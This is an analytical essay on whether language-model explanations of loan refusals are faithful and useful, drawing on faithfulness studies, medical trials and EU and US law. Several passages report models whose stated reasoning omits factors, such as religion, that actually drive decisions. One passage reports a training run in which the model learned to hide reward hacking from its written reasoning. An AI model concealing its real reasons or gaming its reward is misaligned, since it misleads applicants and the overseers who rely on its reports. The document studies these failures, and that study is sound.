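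The method can miss biases because it tests only the factors that a language model proposes. When the researchers instructed a model to apply 40 secret biases, the method found 34 of them. It also counts a factor as mentioned when a model brings it up only to dismiss it. Grok 4.1 Fast brought up one racial factor in 67.5% of its ordinary responses, compared with 6% for GPT-4.1, and in loan cases it described such details as "noted but irrelevant to financial underwriting". If a dismissed factor still shifts the model's decisions, the stated reasoning is false rather than incomplete, but the method doesn't count the factor as unstated.

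These models wrote out their reasoning before giving a decision. The mortgage model built on Qwen3-4B does the same, and its designers hoped that this order would prevent made-up reasons. Garcia's case shows that it may not. The reasoning can lead step by step to the decision while a factor it leaves out determines how it weighs the debt ratio.

### How much an explanation helps with prediction

*A Positive Case for Faithfulness* (Mayne, Kang and colleagues, 2026) reports more encouraging results. Its premise is that a faithful explanation should help an observer predict what the model will do in similar cases. If a model's explanation cites age and chest pain as the reasons a patient probably has heart disease, an observer should be better able to guess the model's answer for a younger patient with the same pain.

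In their test, one language model answers a question and explains its answer. A second model, the predictor, then guesses how the first will answer a related question, once without seeing the explanation and once with it. The two questions come from real data and differ in at most two features. The score, normalized simulatability gain (NSG), is the share of the possible improvement that the explanation delivers:

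NSG = (accuracy with explanation − accuracy without) / (1 − accuracy without)

If the predictor is right in 80 of 100 cases without explanations and 86 with them, it has gained 6 of a possible 20, and NSG is 30%. A score of 0 means explanations don't help, and a negative score means they mislead the predictor more often than they help it.

Mayne and colleagues tested 18 models, including members of the GPT-5, Claude 4.5 and Gemini 3 families, on 7,000 pairs of questions about health, business and ethics. Explanations raised the predictors' accuracy for every model, by 3.8 to 10.8 percentage points, which gives an NSG of 11% to 37%. The results were similar when predictors saw the written reasoning instead of the explanation meant for users. Hong and Roth (2026), in *Do LLM Self-Explanations Help Users Predict Model Behavior?*, also found positive results, using related questions that language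 models had written.

Mayne and colleagues call an explanation highly misleading if it leads all five of their predictors to the wrong answer. Explanations were highly misleading in about 15% of cases for the smallest model and in 6% to 9% for the larger ones. In one moral dilemma, a car would kill four men if it continued and four women if it swerved. GPT-5.2 chose to continue, and explained that when the numbers are equal it follows a principle of not taking active measures. When the researchers swapped the men and the women, it chose to swerve.

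An explanation might help predict a model's behavior simply because it is sensible, whoever wrote it. To test this, Mayne and colleagues replaced each explanation with one by a model from another family that had given the same answer. The models' own explanations were better in every family, by between 1.7 and 4.3 percentage points of normalized simulatability gain (NSG). They take this as evidence that models have some privileged knowledge of themselves. But in every family, the replacement explanations provided roughly nine-tenths of the benefit. In the GPT-5 family, for example, they scored 31.7%, compared with 35.9% for the models' own. Most of the benefit is therefore available from any capable model that guesses at good reasons for the answer, so a lender that asks its model why it refused someone learns only slightly more than it would from another model's guess.

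### Why both results can be right

Mayne and colleagues measure how much explanations help on average over ordinary cases, while Arcuschin and colleagues search for particular factors that the reasoning leaves out and report the ones they find. Explanations can therefore help on average and still leave out particular factors.

Suppose a lender's model generates the explanation that it rejects people whose debt payments exceed 43% of income. An observer correctly predicts 850 of 1,000 related decisions without this explanation and 900 with it. The explanation removes 50 of 150 errors, an NSG of 33%, which is close to the best in the study. Religion, which the explanation doesn't mention, could still be responsible for 37 of the remaining 100 errors.

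The reasoning given for Garcia's rejection is unfaithful in this way. The debt ratio probably did count against him, and with lower debts he might have been approved whatever his religion. But the decision also depended on the sentence about religion, which the reasoning omitted and, by Taylor's standard, had to include.

The studies disagree about which explanations tend to fail. In an income-prediction task, Mayne and colleagues found that misleading explanations were more common when education or occupation changed, but not when race or sex did. They conclude that models mostly struggle to put complicated reasoning into words and aren't hiding social bias. This may be true of the large errors that mislead all five predictors. But a factor that shifts only three decisions in 100 would be hard to detect with this measure, so the finding doesn't rule out the effects that Arcuschin and colleagues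 report.

Both results matter to an applicant. Someone planning a second application can use an explanation that is right about most of the model's behaviour. Someone contesting the refusal needs to know the factor that decided their own case, and an average cannot show whether the letter contains it. Mayne and colleagues accept that their measure may not give enough assurance where safety depends on the worst case.

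### Training models to report their real reasons

If models don't explain themselves faithfully by default, developers might train them to do so. *Self-CTRL* (2026) suggests a training objective that scores an explanation by how well an outside judge can use it to predict the model's behaviour.

Hase and Potts (2026), in *Counterfactual Simulation Training for Chain-of-Thought Faithfulness*, trained large models to give reasoning that reflects what influenced their answers. They added cues to questions, such as a remark that a Stanford professor favours a certain answer, and checked whether the model's answer changed when they removed the cue. Training rewarded reasoning that acknowledged the cue's influence when the cue had made a difference and didn't claim that influence when it hadn't. After training, a monitor that read the reasoning scored 35 points higher, on a 100-point scale, at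 telling whether the cue had made a difference.

The improvement was narrow. With more varied changes to the questions, the same kind of training raised predictive accuracy by only 2 points. The improvement also did not carry over from cues that recommend an answer to cues that advise against one. A lender's model needs to report influences that nobody planted, such as a year out of work or unusual phrasing, so the 2-point gain is the better guide to how much this training would help there.

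Cheah and colleagues trained two models with eight billion parameters, rewarding them when their explanations mentioned an inserted phrase that had changed the decision or left out one that had not. Before training, there was almost no correlation between whether a phrase changed the decision and whether the explanation mentioned it. Afterwards, the correlation reached 0.664 for one model on hints such as "My teacher believes the answer is A". If the model mentions the hint about as often as the hint matters, and each happens half the time, its explanations are right about the hint roughly 83% of the time. That is a large improvement, but an explanation that is wrong about a known influence one time in six is still a poor basis for a letter.

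A second method in the same study taught the models to predict whether a phrase had changed their decision. They learned to do this, but their explanations still left out influences they could detect. The rewarded explanations also became shorter, which made them less likely to name a factor wrongly but gave readers less information. Training on one kind of inserted phrase carried over little or not at all to the other kind. Some of the gain may not come from better disclosure, because Cheah and colleagues determined which phrases mattered before training and didn't check again as the models' decisions changed.

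Admoni and colleagues also had limited success. Their training raised the average correlation between answers and explanations from 0.18 to 0.21 on one set of questions, and improvements found with one method of measuring each word's importance mostly disappeared with another.

*Would this change your answer?* (Karvonen, Ong and colleagues, 2026) uses the most varied training data so far. The data come from an automated investigator that looks for surprising behaviour in ordinary conversations and runs 5 to 15 experiments to find its cause. In one case, a Gemma model misread a short piece of code in 26 of 30 attempts. When the investigator renamed two parameters from "max" and "min" to "a" and "b", the error occurred in only 1 of 30, so the original names had caused most of the errors. Models trained on such results became better at predicting how changes to a prompt would affect them, including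 in settings unlike the training data. Training them to explain their behaviour in their own words, as a refusal letter requires, gave weaker and mixed results.

Training that targets a model's explanations can also make them less reliable. Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026, quoted in Cheng, *Vincent Cheng's Shortform*, 2026) describes a small training run, separate from any production model, that directly targeted the model's written reasoning. Terms related to reward hacking, which means exploiting flaws in the scoring instead of doing the task properly, became 61% less frequent, but the share of hacks that the model did not mention rose from 11.2% to 36.4%. A lender that trains its model to avoid awkward statements in customer letters runs a similar risk, because the model may learn to omit a reason while still acting on it.

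Even fully faithful explanations would solve only part of the problem. Hase and Potts point out that a model trained by their method may defer to the professor as much as before, with the only change being that its explanations disclose this. A faithful letter would have told Garcia that his religion affected the decision, which would have let him challenge the refusal, but the lender would still have to change how the model decides.

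### How many wrong letters are acceptable

Suppose a lender refuses 100,000 people a year and 7% of its letters are misleading, about the rate for the larger models in Mayne and colleagues' study. Then 7,000 people would be misled, and some would spend a year paying off debts that weren't the reason they were refused a mortgage. The study didn't test refusal letters, so the real rate could be higher or lower. But the lender could have used a scorecard, where the deductions in the letter are the actual reasons unless the file contains a mistake. If it uses a language model instead, its letters should be about as reliable. One wrong letter in 100, roughly what one might tolerate in clerical work, seems a defensible upper limit. Loan officers misreport their reasons too, but that doesn't justify a higher limit when the letters are inexpensive to check.

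That limit makes sense only for scattered errors. A 1% error rate would be unacceptable if all the wrong letters went to members of one religion, or if they all concealed the same forbidden factor. A lender that finds such a pattern has to remove it, however few people it affects.

The applicant is least able to detect either kind of error, because they see only one file, one decision and one letter that sounds reasonable. The loan officer can do only slightly better. If the letter gives debt payments of 47% of income as the reason for a denial, the officer can confirm the figure but not whether it affected the decision.

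The lender can find out by lowering the payments to 42%, leaving the rest of the file unchanged and running the application 30 times. If refusals drop from 28 to 3, the debts caused most of the refusals. If they drop only to 25, the letter is probably wrong. But if high debts and late payments would each have been enough for a refusal, changing either alone has no effect, although both are genuine reasons. The lender therefore has to change factors together as well as separately.

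Such experiments are affordable for a mortgage lender, since Karvonen and colleagues put the cost of one of their investigations at $1 to $2. If the lender checked 300 randomly chosen letters and found no wrong reasons, the rule of thumb for test cases would give it about 95% confidence that fewer than 1% of its letters are wrong. But this would show only that the stated reasons mattered. It is harder to show that no unstated reason did, and Arcuschin and colleagues used 2,500 pairs of applications to establish the 3.7-point effect of religion. The lender also has to test the version of the model it uses. Wang, Feldhus and colleagues (2026), in *Can Large Language Models Still Explain Themselves?*, found that compressing a model to make it cheaper to run, a common practice, lowered the faithfulness of its explanations by up to 3.9%.

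Tools that read a model's internal activity can't yet replace these experiments. Karvonen and colleagues gave a predictor access to three of them, including the method that translates internal activity into words, and had it predict whether a change to a prompt would alter the model's behaviour. None of the tools made its predictions more accurate than they were from the conversation alone. The descriptions from that method usually mentioned both the factor and the behaviour, but they stated that the factor caused the behaviour in only 0.6% of the cases where it did.

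A regulator or an independent auditor could run the same experiments as the lender. They would need realistic applications and permission to submit altered copies, but not the model's parameters, so a lender can't refuse on the grounds that the model is a trade secret. Without these experiments, no one can tell whether a letter is faithful.

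## Whether explanations help the people who receive them

A refusal letter can be true but useless to the applicant. For example, an applicant might score 570 against a pass mark of 600, after losing 40 points for late payments and 15 for a high debt ratio. If the letter mentions only the debt ratio, the applicant may spend a year paying off debts, reapply with 585 points and be refused again. Waiting for the late payments to drop off the record would have raised the score to 610.

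This letter could easily pass a test for faithfulness, because the debt ratio did count against the applicant. An explanation's usefulness depends on what the reader needs to do with it. An applicant may want to plan a second application or contest the first decision, and Vredenburgh counts both as self-advocacy. A loan officer or a doctor needs to notice when the model is wrong.

### What to change next time

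In *Counterfactual Explanations without Opening the Black Box*, Wachter, Mittelstadt and Russell (2017) proposed counterfactual explanations, which tell people what different facts would have led to a different result. In their example, a lender refuses a loan to someone who earns £30,000 and explains that it would have offered the loan if they had earned £45,000 and everything else had been the same.

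A lender can produce a counterfactual explanation without knowing how its model works. It searches for the smallest change to the applicant's file that would lead the model to approve it. This takes little computing, reveals few trade secrets and works for any model that the lender can run repeatedly. Wachter and colleagues hoped that counterfactuals would help people understand a decision, contest it and find out what to change.

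Several counterfactuals are usually true at once. The same applicant might also have succeeded with less debt or by asking for a smaller loan. Wachter and colleagues suggest offering a varied set, since the smallest change isn't always one the person can make. Huang and Grote (2026) point out in *Counterfactual Explanations and the Scope of Contestability* that it does not help a rejected job applicant to be told they would have got an interview if they had been three years younger.

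Huang and Grote also describe Karimi and colleagues' objection that changing one fact often changes others. An applicant might reach £45,000 by moving to a better-paid job, but this would reset their time in their current job, which might make the model less likely to approve them. A counterfactual describes a file that the model would approve, but not how the applicant could change their circumstances to match it.

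### When one true reason isn't enough

*Right Reason, Wrong Advice* (Arunkumar V, 2026) studies refusals in which fixed rules make the decision and a language model only writes the explanation. In one case, based on the rules for US public housing, a family has net assets above the $100,000 limit and also owns a home it could live in. Either fact bars it from admission. Gemma-4-12B, a small open model, correctly explained that the family's assets were too high and cited the right regulation. But if the family brought its assets under the limit and reapplied, the agency would refuse it again because of the home.

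The missing property is recourse validity. An explanation has it if changing the facts it cites could turn the refusal into an approval while everything else, including what the person is asking for, stays the same. To test for it, a program first finds every reason for the refusal. A reason is a set of facts that guarantees refusal whatever the other facts are, and that would no longer do so if any fact were removed from the set. The explanation passes only if it cites at least one changeable fact from every reason. In the housing case, the reasons are {assets} and {home}. They share no fact, so a family that resolves one would still be refused because of the other. If all the reasons shared a changeable fact, citing that fact alone would be enough.

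Arunkumar V tested seven sets of rules, four that control access to computer systems and three that govern food assistance, public housing and student aid. In six of the sets, when a refusal had two or more reasons, no single reason was enough in at least 95% of cases. These are percentages of possible combinations of facts, so they don't show how many real families are in this position.

The study scored 141,750 explanations by 20 models. On refusals with several reasons, the five leading commercial models, including Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-6.1 Sol, gave explanations with recourse validity 92% to 99% of the time. The rate for eleven small open models was 23% to 70%. The mortgage model built on Qwen3-4B is smaller than any of those eleven. When a refusal had four or more reasons, the leading models' average fell to 84%.

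Checking that an explanation is correct does not catch the failure. The study measured each check by its AUC, here the probability that the check scores a useful explanation above a useless one. When a refusal had only one reason, checking whether the explanation cited a true reason gave an AUC of 0.93 for the small models. When there were several reasons, the AUC was 0.49 for all 20 models, no better than guessing. When language models were asked to judge whether the reasons were correct, they gave high marks to between 84% and 89% of explanations, useful or not. But when Arunkumar V asked them whether acting on the explanation would get the request approved, the best judge had an AUC of 0.97. A compliance team that checks letters only for accuracy would therefore approve the housing letter.

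Some remedies worked much better than others:

| Remedy | Effect on recourse validity when there were several reasons |
|---|---|
| Ask for every rule that caused the refusal | Rose by 14 to 61 points in the 14 open models that started below 90% |
| Let the model reason before it answers | Four open models rose from 40–77% to 89–99% |
| Ask what the person would need to change | Between 6 points worse and 2 points better in three small models |
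| Give the model the complete list of reasons | The same three models averaged 95% |

The third remedy is effectively a request for a counterfactual explanation, and it made little difference. A model that overlooks the home when explaining the refusal will probably also overlook it when giving advice.

Recourse validity is also a lenient test, because an explanation can cite the right facts and still propose the wrong change. Arunkumar V had 13 of the models write to the applicant, then applied exactly the changes they proposed. Depending on the model, between 8% and 56% of the explanations led to approval. In the three benefit programmes, between 45% and 86% of the refusals with several reasons would have stood whatever the applicant did, because of facts such as citizenship. A useful letter would tell these applicants that they can't do anything to qualify, but the study didn't measure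 whether the models' letters do so.

A lender with a scorecard can avoid most of these failures. The program that adds up the points can also search for every combination of changes that reaches 600, and the language model only has to put the list into words. If the language model itself makes the decision, there are no written rules to search, so the lender has to find the changes by experiment, as it does when checking whether a letter is faithful, and can't be sure it has found them all.

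### What an applicant needs in order to contest

Huang and Grote argue that the same counterfactual explanation rarely helps a person both to plan a second application, which assumes the first refusal was right, and to contest that refusal. Their reason is that planning requires facts the person can change, while a complaint of discrimination usually concerns facts they can't, such as race or age. In their example, Kenji would have got a job if he had one more year of experience, but also if he were white. A company that tells him only about the experience has told the truth but concealed his best ground for complaint. Sullivan and Kasirzadeh call this kind of selection explanation hacking.

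Requiring companies to report every relevant counterfactual would be difficult. A woman who isn't white might have been refused an interview even as a white woman or as a man who isn't white, but offered one as a white man. Checking every combination of five protected characteristics takes 31 tests, even with only one alternative for each. Huang and Grote propose letting people submit a limited number of altered files to the model themselves. Kenji could then test the counterfactual that the company would rather not report.

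A counterfactual can also seem like stronger evidence against a decision than it is. Freiesleben, Meding and König (2026), in *Explainable AI Isn't Enough! Rethinking Algorithmic Contestability*, judge lenders' decisions by the lenders' own standard. Suppose a lender wants to approve everyone whose true probability of repaying, given the facts about them, is above 90%. A refusal is mistaken if the applicant's true probability is above 90% but the lender's model or data put it below.

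Suppose a counterfactual shows that the applicant would have been approved with an income $40 a month higher. If two such similar people should get the same decision, one of the decisions is mistaken, but it could be the approval. Freiesleben and colleagues prove that two other popular methods, LIME and Anchors, have similar limits. LIME estimates whether each fact pushed the score up or down for files like the applicant's. If it indicates that asking for a larger loan improves someone's chances, the model is probably wrong about some of those files, but the refusal may still be right. Anchors looks for a few facts that almost always produce the same decision. It too can reveal only that the model is wrong about some similar file, which may not be the applicant's.

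These results don't undermine Kenji's complaint. He objects that the company relied on his race at all, whether or not the prediction of his performance was correct, and Freiesleben and colleagues deliberately leave such ethical objections aside. Huang and Grote also require only enough evidence to start a review. A suspicious pattern in how the model treats files similar to the applicant's could be enough, though most models make errors on some cases.

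Freiesleben and colleagues identify three kinds of evidence that can justify reversing a decision. One is evidence that corrects a wrong fact and so changes the result, such as proof that an applicant had already paid off a car loan recorded as unpaid. Another is relevant evidence that the model never received. For example, a student accused of cheating can produce earlier drafts of the essay, and a mortgage applicant can show a signed job offer.

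The third is disagreement among equally good models. Suppose the lender's training procedure could just as easily have produced any of 100 models, of which 70 would refuse the applicant and 30 would approve. Only one answer is right, so Freiesleben and colleagues conclude that a model chosen at random from these has at least a 30% chance of being wrong about this person. This is weaker evidence than a corrected mistake, because most of the models would still refuse the applicant. It seems a good reason for a loan officer to look at the file again, but not for automatic approval.

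A lender that uses a language model could supply the first two kinds of evidence fairly easily by showing applicants the facts it took from their files, accepting corrections and additions, and running the model again. Freiesleben and colleagues also want applicants to be able to test other inputs, much as Huang and Grote do, though they acknowledge that this might expose proprietary information. None of this helps if the institution ignores what the applicant finds. *Beyond Explanation* gives the example of a credit bureau that acknowledges an error but doesn't update the record.

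### Whether a model's reasons expose its mistakes

A loan officer who receives a recommendation with reasons has to decide whether to accept it. The reasons help with that decision if they look convincing when the recommendation is right and unconvincing when it is wrong. Zhu, Truong and colleagues (2026) call this property error verifiability in *Justified or Just Convincing?*

Nineteen undergraduates judged whether language models had answered competition maths problems correctly. They were right 83.6% of the time when they saw only the answer and 80.9% when they also saw the model's justification. The difference is about four judgements out of 150, so it isn't evidence that justifications do harm, but they clearly didn't help much. When language models had to judge the answers without first reasoning, seeing justifications raised their accuracy from 55% to 85%. Justifications may therefore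 be more useful to readers who would otherwise be guessing.

More accurate models didn't give reasons that made their mistakes easier to catch. Zhu and colleagues compared seven models on five sets of questions, using language models as readers, and the most accurate models tended to have some of the lowest scores for error verifiability. In one small model, the researchers traced part of the problem to training on people's preferences between answers. Before this training, readers who would have accepted a wrong maths answer on its own caught the mistake 72% of the time after reading the justification. Afterwards they caught it 60% of the time, probably because the training had made bad reasoning more fluent.

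Rewriting the justifications in a different style didn't help, and neither did having the model express its confidence more accurately. Two methods that added new information did help. For maths, the researchers compared the answer with the model's other attempts at the same problem and pointed out inconsistencies. For factual questions, they added the results of an outside fact-check. If this carries over to lending, a loan officer would learn more from a note that the model recommended approval in two of five runs, or that the income in the letter doesn't match the payslip, than from a better-written paragraph of reasons.

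### Doctors with and without explanations

The usefulness of explanations has been disputed in medicine for years. In *Beware Explanations from AI in Health Care* (2021), Babic, Gerke and colleagues advised regulators not to require explanations for opaque models. A post hoc explanation only approximates what the model did, so they argue that it gives doctors "ersatz understanding", the false impression that they understand the model better. The explanation may also change completely when a few pixels of an input image change. Doctors may build a neat story around it and become overconfident. Requiring explanations could also keep the most accurate models off the market if they are too complex to approximate.

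Like London, Babic and colleagues would rather have clinical trials in which doctors use the software. They make an exception for allocating scarce treatment. If a model's predictions of kidney damage determine who gets a dialysis machine, they think fairness may require a model designed so that people can understand it, even if it is somewhat less accurate.

Hatherley, Munch and Bjerring (2025), in *In defence of post-hoc explanations in medical AI*, reply that an approximation can still be useful. They repeat Zerilli and colleagues' point that people already rely on approximate explanations from other people. A doctor who can predict how the output would change with a different test result can better decide how much weight to give the output. Hatherley and colleagues cite a study by Senoner and colleagues in which radiologists looked for lung lesions in chest X-rays. The radiologists were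 4.7 percentage points more accurate with maps of the areas that had influenced the model than with the model's output alone. They were also more likely to follow the model when it was right and overrule it when it was wrong.

The defence is limited, because an approximate explanation might help a doctor who has other evidence about the patient but still mislead a refused applicant who has to act on it alone. Hatherley and colleagues imagine a manager who cites lack of money when rejecting a proposal, but is really worried about how it would affect the manager's own job. Lack of money may be a good justification, but an employee who finds the money will still be refused.

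Experiments on doctors have had mixed results. In *Measuring the impact of AI in the diagnosis of hospitalized patients* (Jabbour, Fouhey and Shepard, 2023), clinicians diagnosed the causes of acute respiratory failure, and half of them saw heat maps of the chest X-ray regions the model used. A 2026 review, *Which explainable AI methods in medical imaging are clinically impactful?*, describes an experiment in which 35 neurosurgeons read brain scans first without AI, then with a model's prediction, and then with both the prediction and a heat map. In *The effect of medical explanations from large language models on diagnostic accuracy* (Spitzer, Hendriks and colleagues, 2026), 101 US radiologists were given 20 cases each. Some worked alone, while the others received advice from GPT-4 in one of three formats: a single diagnosis, a list of five possible diagnoses with short justifications, or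 a diagnosis with step-by-step reasoning.

The table shows how many percentage points more accurate each group was with AI than without it:

| Participants | Type of explanation | AI without explanation | AI with explanation |
|---|---|---:|---:|
| Hospital clinicians | Heat map | 2.9 | 4.4 |
| Neurosurgeons | Heat map | 5.2 | 6.0 |
| Radiologists | Step-by-step reasoning | 5.0 | 12.2 |
| Radiologists | List of five diagnoses | 5.0 | 2.5 |

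The heat maps added 1.5 points at most, and for the neurosurgeons this gain was not statistically significant. The clinicians' figures come from a sound model, but Jabbour and colleagues also tested deliberately biased ones, including one that gave a high probability of pneumonia to any patient aged 80 or over. In the University of Michigan's account of the study, *Clinicians could be fooled by biased AI, despite explanations*, Malcom and Smith report that the biased models reduced clinicians' accuracy by 11.3 points. The heat maps showed that the models were relying on irrelevant features, such as low bone density, but seeing the maps didn't help clinicians recover the lost accuracy. Doctors had spotted the asthma rule at once because it was a plain sentence about a disease they knew. With a coloured patch over a patient's bones, they have to work out both what the model was responding to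 and why that was wrong.

Step-by-step reasoning from a language model looks much more promising, but the 12.2-point result is less secure than it appears. GPT-4's diagnoses were correct in 80% of cases when it reasoned step by step, compared with 75% when it gave a single answer, so the radiologists who saw its reasoning also received better advice. The reasoning still had an advantage after Spitzer and colleagues adjusted for this difference statistically, but not when they looked only at cases where the advice was equally right or wrong in every format. That second check, however, discards many of the cases in which advice could make a difference.

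Spitzer and colleagues think step-by-step reasoning helped radiologists recognise the model's errors, but their figures support this only in comparison with the list of five diagnoses. When the first diagnosis on the list was wrong, radiologists adopted it in 63% to 80% of cases, perhaps because five options made the list seem complete. They adopted wrong diagnoses in 30% of cases when the model gave its reasoning and in 25% to 31% when it gave only a diagnosis, so adding the reasoning did not help them catch mistakes. It did make them slightly more willing to follow correct advice. Current models make fewer mistakes than GPT-4 did but, if Zhu and colleagues are right, their mistakes may be harder to spot.

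Some studies can't detect this problem because they include only correct advice. *Explainable AI decision support improves accuracy during telehealth strep throat screening* found that explanations made clinicians more accurate, but every recommendation in the experiment was correct. When the model is always right, anything that makes people agree with it raises their accuracy, even an explanation with no content. Babic and colleagues are right that regulators shouldn't treat an attached explanation as a safeguard in itself, but some explanations do improve decisions, as Hatherley and colleagues rightly say. A hospital can find out whether its explanations do by testing their format on its own doctors, with some of the advice deliberately wrong.

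### Explanations people would rather not see

These experiments showed participants the explanation, but staff at work may be able to choose whether to look at it. According to the Harvard Business School AI Institute's *Explanations on Mute*, the economist Alex Chan had people act as loan officers and decide which of two unemployed borrowers would get a real, interest-free loan of $10,000. An AI system had rated one borrower low risk and the other high risk. About 80% of participants chose to see the ratings, but only about 45% chose to see an explanation when Chan offered one.

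The difference was larger among participants who earned a bigger bonus if the borrower repaid. They were keener than others to see the ratings and more likely to avoid the explanations, especially if Chan had told them that the explanations might involve race and gender. In a version that drew attention to fairness audits, they were about 10 percentage points more likely to skip the explanation than participants with no stake in repayment. This gap almost vanished when Chan replaced the demographic details with arbitrary ones. The participants therefore seem to have been avoiding learning that a profitable choice might be discriminatory, not just saving themselves some reading.

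A second experiment removed the question of fairness, and people still undervalued explanations. The system had rated a loan as high risk, possibly because the borrower had been out of work for two years. Participants stated how much they would pay to learn whether the employment gap was the cause. Chan then told them, for free, that the borrower had spent those years earning a professional certificate. This made the explanation more valuable, because if the gap had caused the rating, participants would now know to distrust the rating. Yet they lowered their offers by 25.6%. Their offers rose (by 23.7%) only when Chan led them through the reasoning.

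This weakens the case for leaving transparency to the market. The lender chooses the model, but the applicant bears the consequences of an unexplained refusal. A lender that profits from accurate ratings may prefer not to know that they depend on race. Even a lender without that motive may pay too little for explanations because it doesn't see how its officers would combine them with what they already know. Low demand for explanations is therefore poor evidence that they have little value.

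Applicants can't easily correct this by choosing lenders that explain their decisions well. In *Human-centered explanation does not fit all* (2025), some participants preferred explanations of loan decisions that matched their existing beliefs, such as that income or a job is what counts. A lender that competes on customer satisfaction could therefore do well by citing income in every letter, even when income wasn't the reason.

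Chan's participants were playing the part of loan officers, whereas a real lender has to consider lawsuits, which could make it more eager either to discover discrimination or to avoid having a record of it. Still, if real loan officers behaved like Chan's participants, they would leave more than half of the explanations unread under a rule that merely made them available. The experiments are therefore a reason to produce an explanation with every decision and to have it checked by someone whose pay doesn't depend on the loans.

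## What the law requires

Several legal systems give people a right to reasons when a lender turns them down. Most of these laws require an explanation of the individual decision, and some also require disclosure and documentation. None of the main laws requires a lender to use a model whose internal workings people can understand.

### The European right to an explanation

The EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) restricts decisions that rest solely on automated processing and have legal or similarly serious effects on someone. Article 22 allows such a decision only if a contract makes it necessary, a law authorises it or the person explicitly consents. If the decision relies on a contract or consent, the person can demand human intervention, put their point of view and contest the decision. Article 15(1)(h) also entitles them to "meaningful information about the logic involved".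 The phrase "an explanation of the decision" appears only in the preamble, so lawyers disputed for years whether the regulation contained a right to explanation.

The word "solely" left companies an obvious loophole. SCHUFA, a German credit bureau, used it when a woman asked about the score that had led a lender to refuse her a loan. The bureau told her the score and outlined its methods, but withheld the factors and their weights as trade secrets and said its clients made the actual decisions. The German court hearing her case saw that she might then get no explanation from anyone, because the bureau wouldn't owe her one for a decision it hadn't made and the lender didn't have the information to give one.

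The EU's highest court, the CJEU (2023), closed this gap by ruling that calculating a score is itself an automated decision if the lender "draws strongly" on it. According to Law360's *Major EU AI Banking Ruling Will Reverberate Across Sectors*, the court noted that a poor score led the bank to refuse the loan in almost all cases. The ruling concerned a score that one company passed to another, but its reasoning could also be a problem for any lender whose loan officers sign whatever the lender's own model recommends.

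The CJEU considered what the explanation must contain in *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* (2025). A mobile phone company had refused a customer, CK, a contract costing €10 a month because the credit agency Dun & Bradstreet had automatically assessed her as a poor risk. The agency told her only that it had given certain socio-demographic data about her "equal weighting". The score it sent her indicated very good credit standing, which contradicted the assessment that led to the refusal. In 2019, an Austrian court ruled that the agency had not given her meaningful information. The agency sent nothing more, and the city authorities in Vienna refused to enforce the ruling.

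CK went back to court, where an expert proposed that the agency give her the mathematical formula, the value it had assigned her for each factor, and the ranges of data that received the same value. To let her check this information, the agency would also have to list the scores it had produced with the same rule in the six months before and after hers.

The CJEU instead held that people have a right to an explanation of the "procedure and principles actually applied" to their data. A company can't satisfy this right by sending a complex formula or describing every step of the calculation, because neither is concise and intelligible. The company also can't refuse to explain on the grounds that the calculation is complicated. The person must be able to understand which of their data the company used. For a credit profile, the national court could find it enough to tell CK how far different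 data would have changed the result, which amounts to a counterfactual explanation.

The judgment bases the right on people's need to contest decisions, which they can't do effectively without understanding the reasons. This is close to Vredenburgh's argument from self-advocacy. The words "actually applied" also make faithfulness a legal requirement. If the agency produced one result for CK and another for the phone company, it has to explain how it reached the one used in the decision.

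However, the court did not adopt the expert's list, so CK has no general right to the materials she would need to check an explanation herself. She could tell something was wrong because the score contradicted the refusal. She would have had no sign of a problem if she had been given a false but plausible reason.

Companies can't avoid the duty by claiming that the information is secret. A company that believes an explanation would reveal a trade secret must give the information to the data protection authority or a court, which then decides how much the person may see. An Austrian law generally denied access whenever it would compromise a business secret, and the CJEU held that the GDPR doesn't allow such a blanket rule. The right is strong in law but can be slow to enforce. The CJEU ruled more than five years after CK won her first case.

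### Newer European rules

The EU's new Consumer Credit Directive has applied since 20 November 2026 and drops the word "solely". Under Article 18(8), a borrower can ask for a clear and comprehensible explanation whenever a creditworthiness assessment involves automated processing of personal data. The explanation has to cover the logic and risks of the processing and its effect on the decision. The borrower can also respond and ask the lender to review the result. These rights apply even if a loan officer signs off on the decision. But the directive excludes mortgages, so the applicant with the year out of work would have to rely on the GDPR.

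Article 86 of the AI Act applies when an organisation uses the output of a high-risk AI system, such as one that assesses people's creditworthiness, to make a decision that seriously affects someone. That person can ask the organisation for "clear and meaningful explanations" of the system's role and the main elements of the decision. The decision need not be fully automated, so this right extends to models that only advise.

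It is less clear when people will be able to invoke Article 86 of the AI Act. The EU amended the Act in July 2026, and the National Law Review reports that the rules for stand-alone high-risk systems, including those for credit assessment, will now apply from 2 December 2027 instead of 2 August 2026. White & Case's *EU AI Omnibus enters into force, amending the AI Act* describes the delay as covering most of the high-risk obligations in Chapter III. Article 86 is in a different chapter, which suggests that the delay does not affect it. But the rules that determine which systems are high-risk are in Chapter III, so a lender could argue that nobody can invoke Article 86 until those rules apply. For now, the GDPR is the safer basis for a claim.

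### Refusing credit in the United States

American lenders have had to give reasons for refusing credit since the 1970s, whether a program or a person makes the decision. In its official commentary, *Comment for 1002.9*, the federal Consumer Financial Protection Bureau says the reasons must "accurately describe the factors actually considered or scored". A lender that uses a scoring system must disclose every factor that was a principal reason, even if the applicant would find it puzzling, as in the commentary's example of the age of the applicant's car.

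Lenders can choose how to identify the principal reasons. The commentary describes two acceptable methods, both of which look for the factors on which the applicant fell furthest below an average. One uses the average for applicants who only just passed, and the other uses the average for all applicants. Suppose a scorecard gives these points:

| Factor | Applicant | Average of those who just passed | Average of all applicants |
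|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Debt ratio | 25 | 45 | 50 |
| Late payments | 20 | 35 | 48 |

By the first method, the applicant is 20 points short on debt and 15 on late payments, so debt is the main reason. By the second, the shortfalls are 25 and 28, so late payments are the main reason. Both answers are lawful and accurate. On a scorecard with a dozen factors, the two methods could produce different lists, since the commentary advises that giving more than four reasons is unlikely to help the applicant.

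A language model doesn't assign points to each factor, so a lender can't apply either method directly. The commentary also accepts other methods that produce substantially similar results, which may include changing one fact at a time and measuring the effect on the recommendation.

The CFPB's *Consumer Financial Protection Circular 2022-03* (2022) addressed credit decisions based on complex algorithms. According to the ABA Banking Journal (2022), the bureau told lenders that they could not excuse a breach by claiming that their technology was "too complicated or opaque to understand". The bureau withdrew the circular on 12 May 2025, along with a later one on the sample forms for refusal notices, according to Morgan Lewis' *CFPB Guidance Tracker Rescinded & Remaining*. These were two of nearly 70 guidance documents that it revoked that month. The withdrawal removed a useful warning but did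 not change the duty itself, and the commentary still contains no exception for lenders that don't understand their own models.

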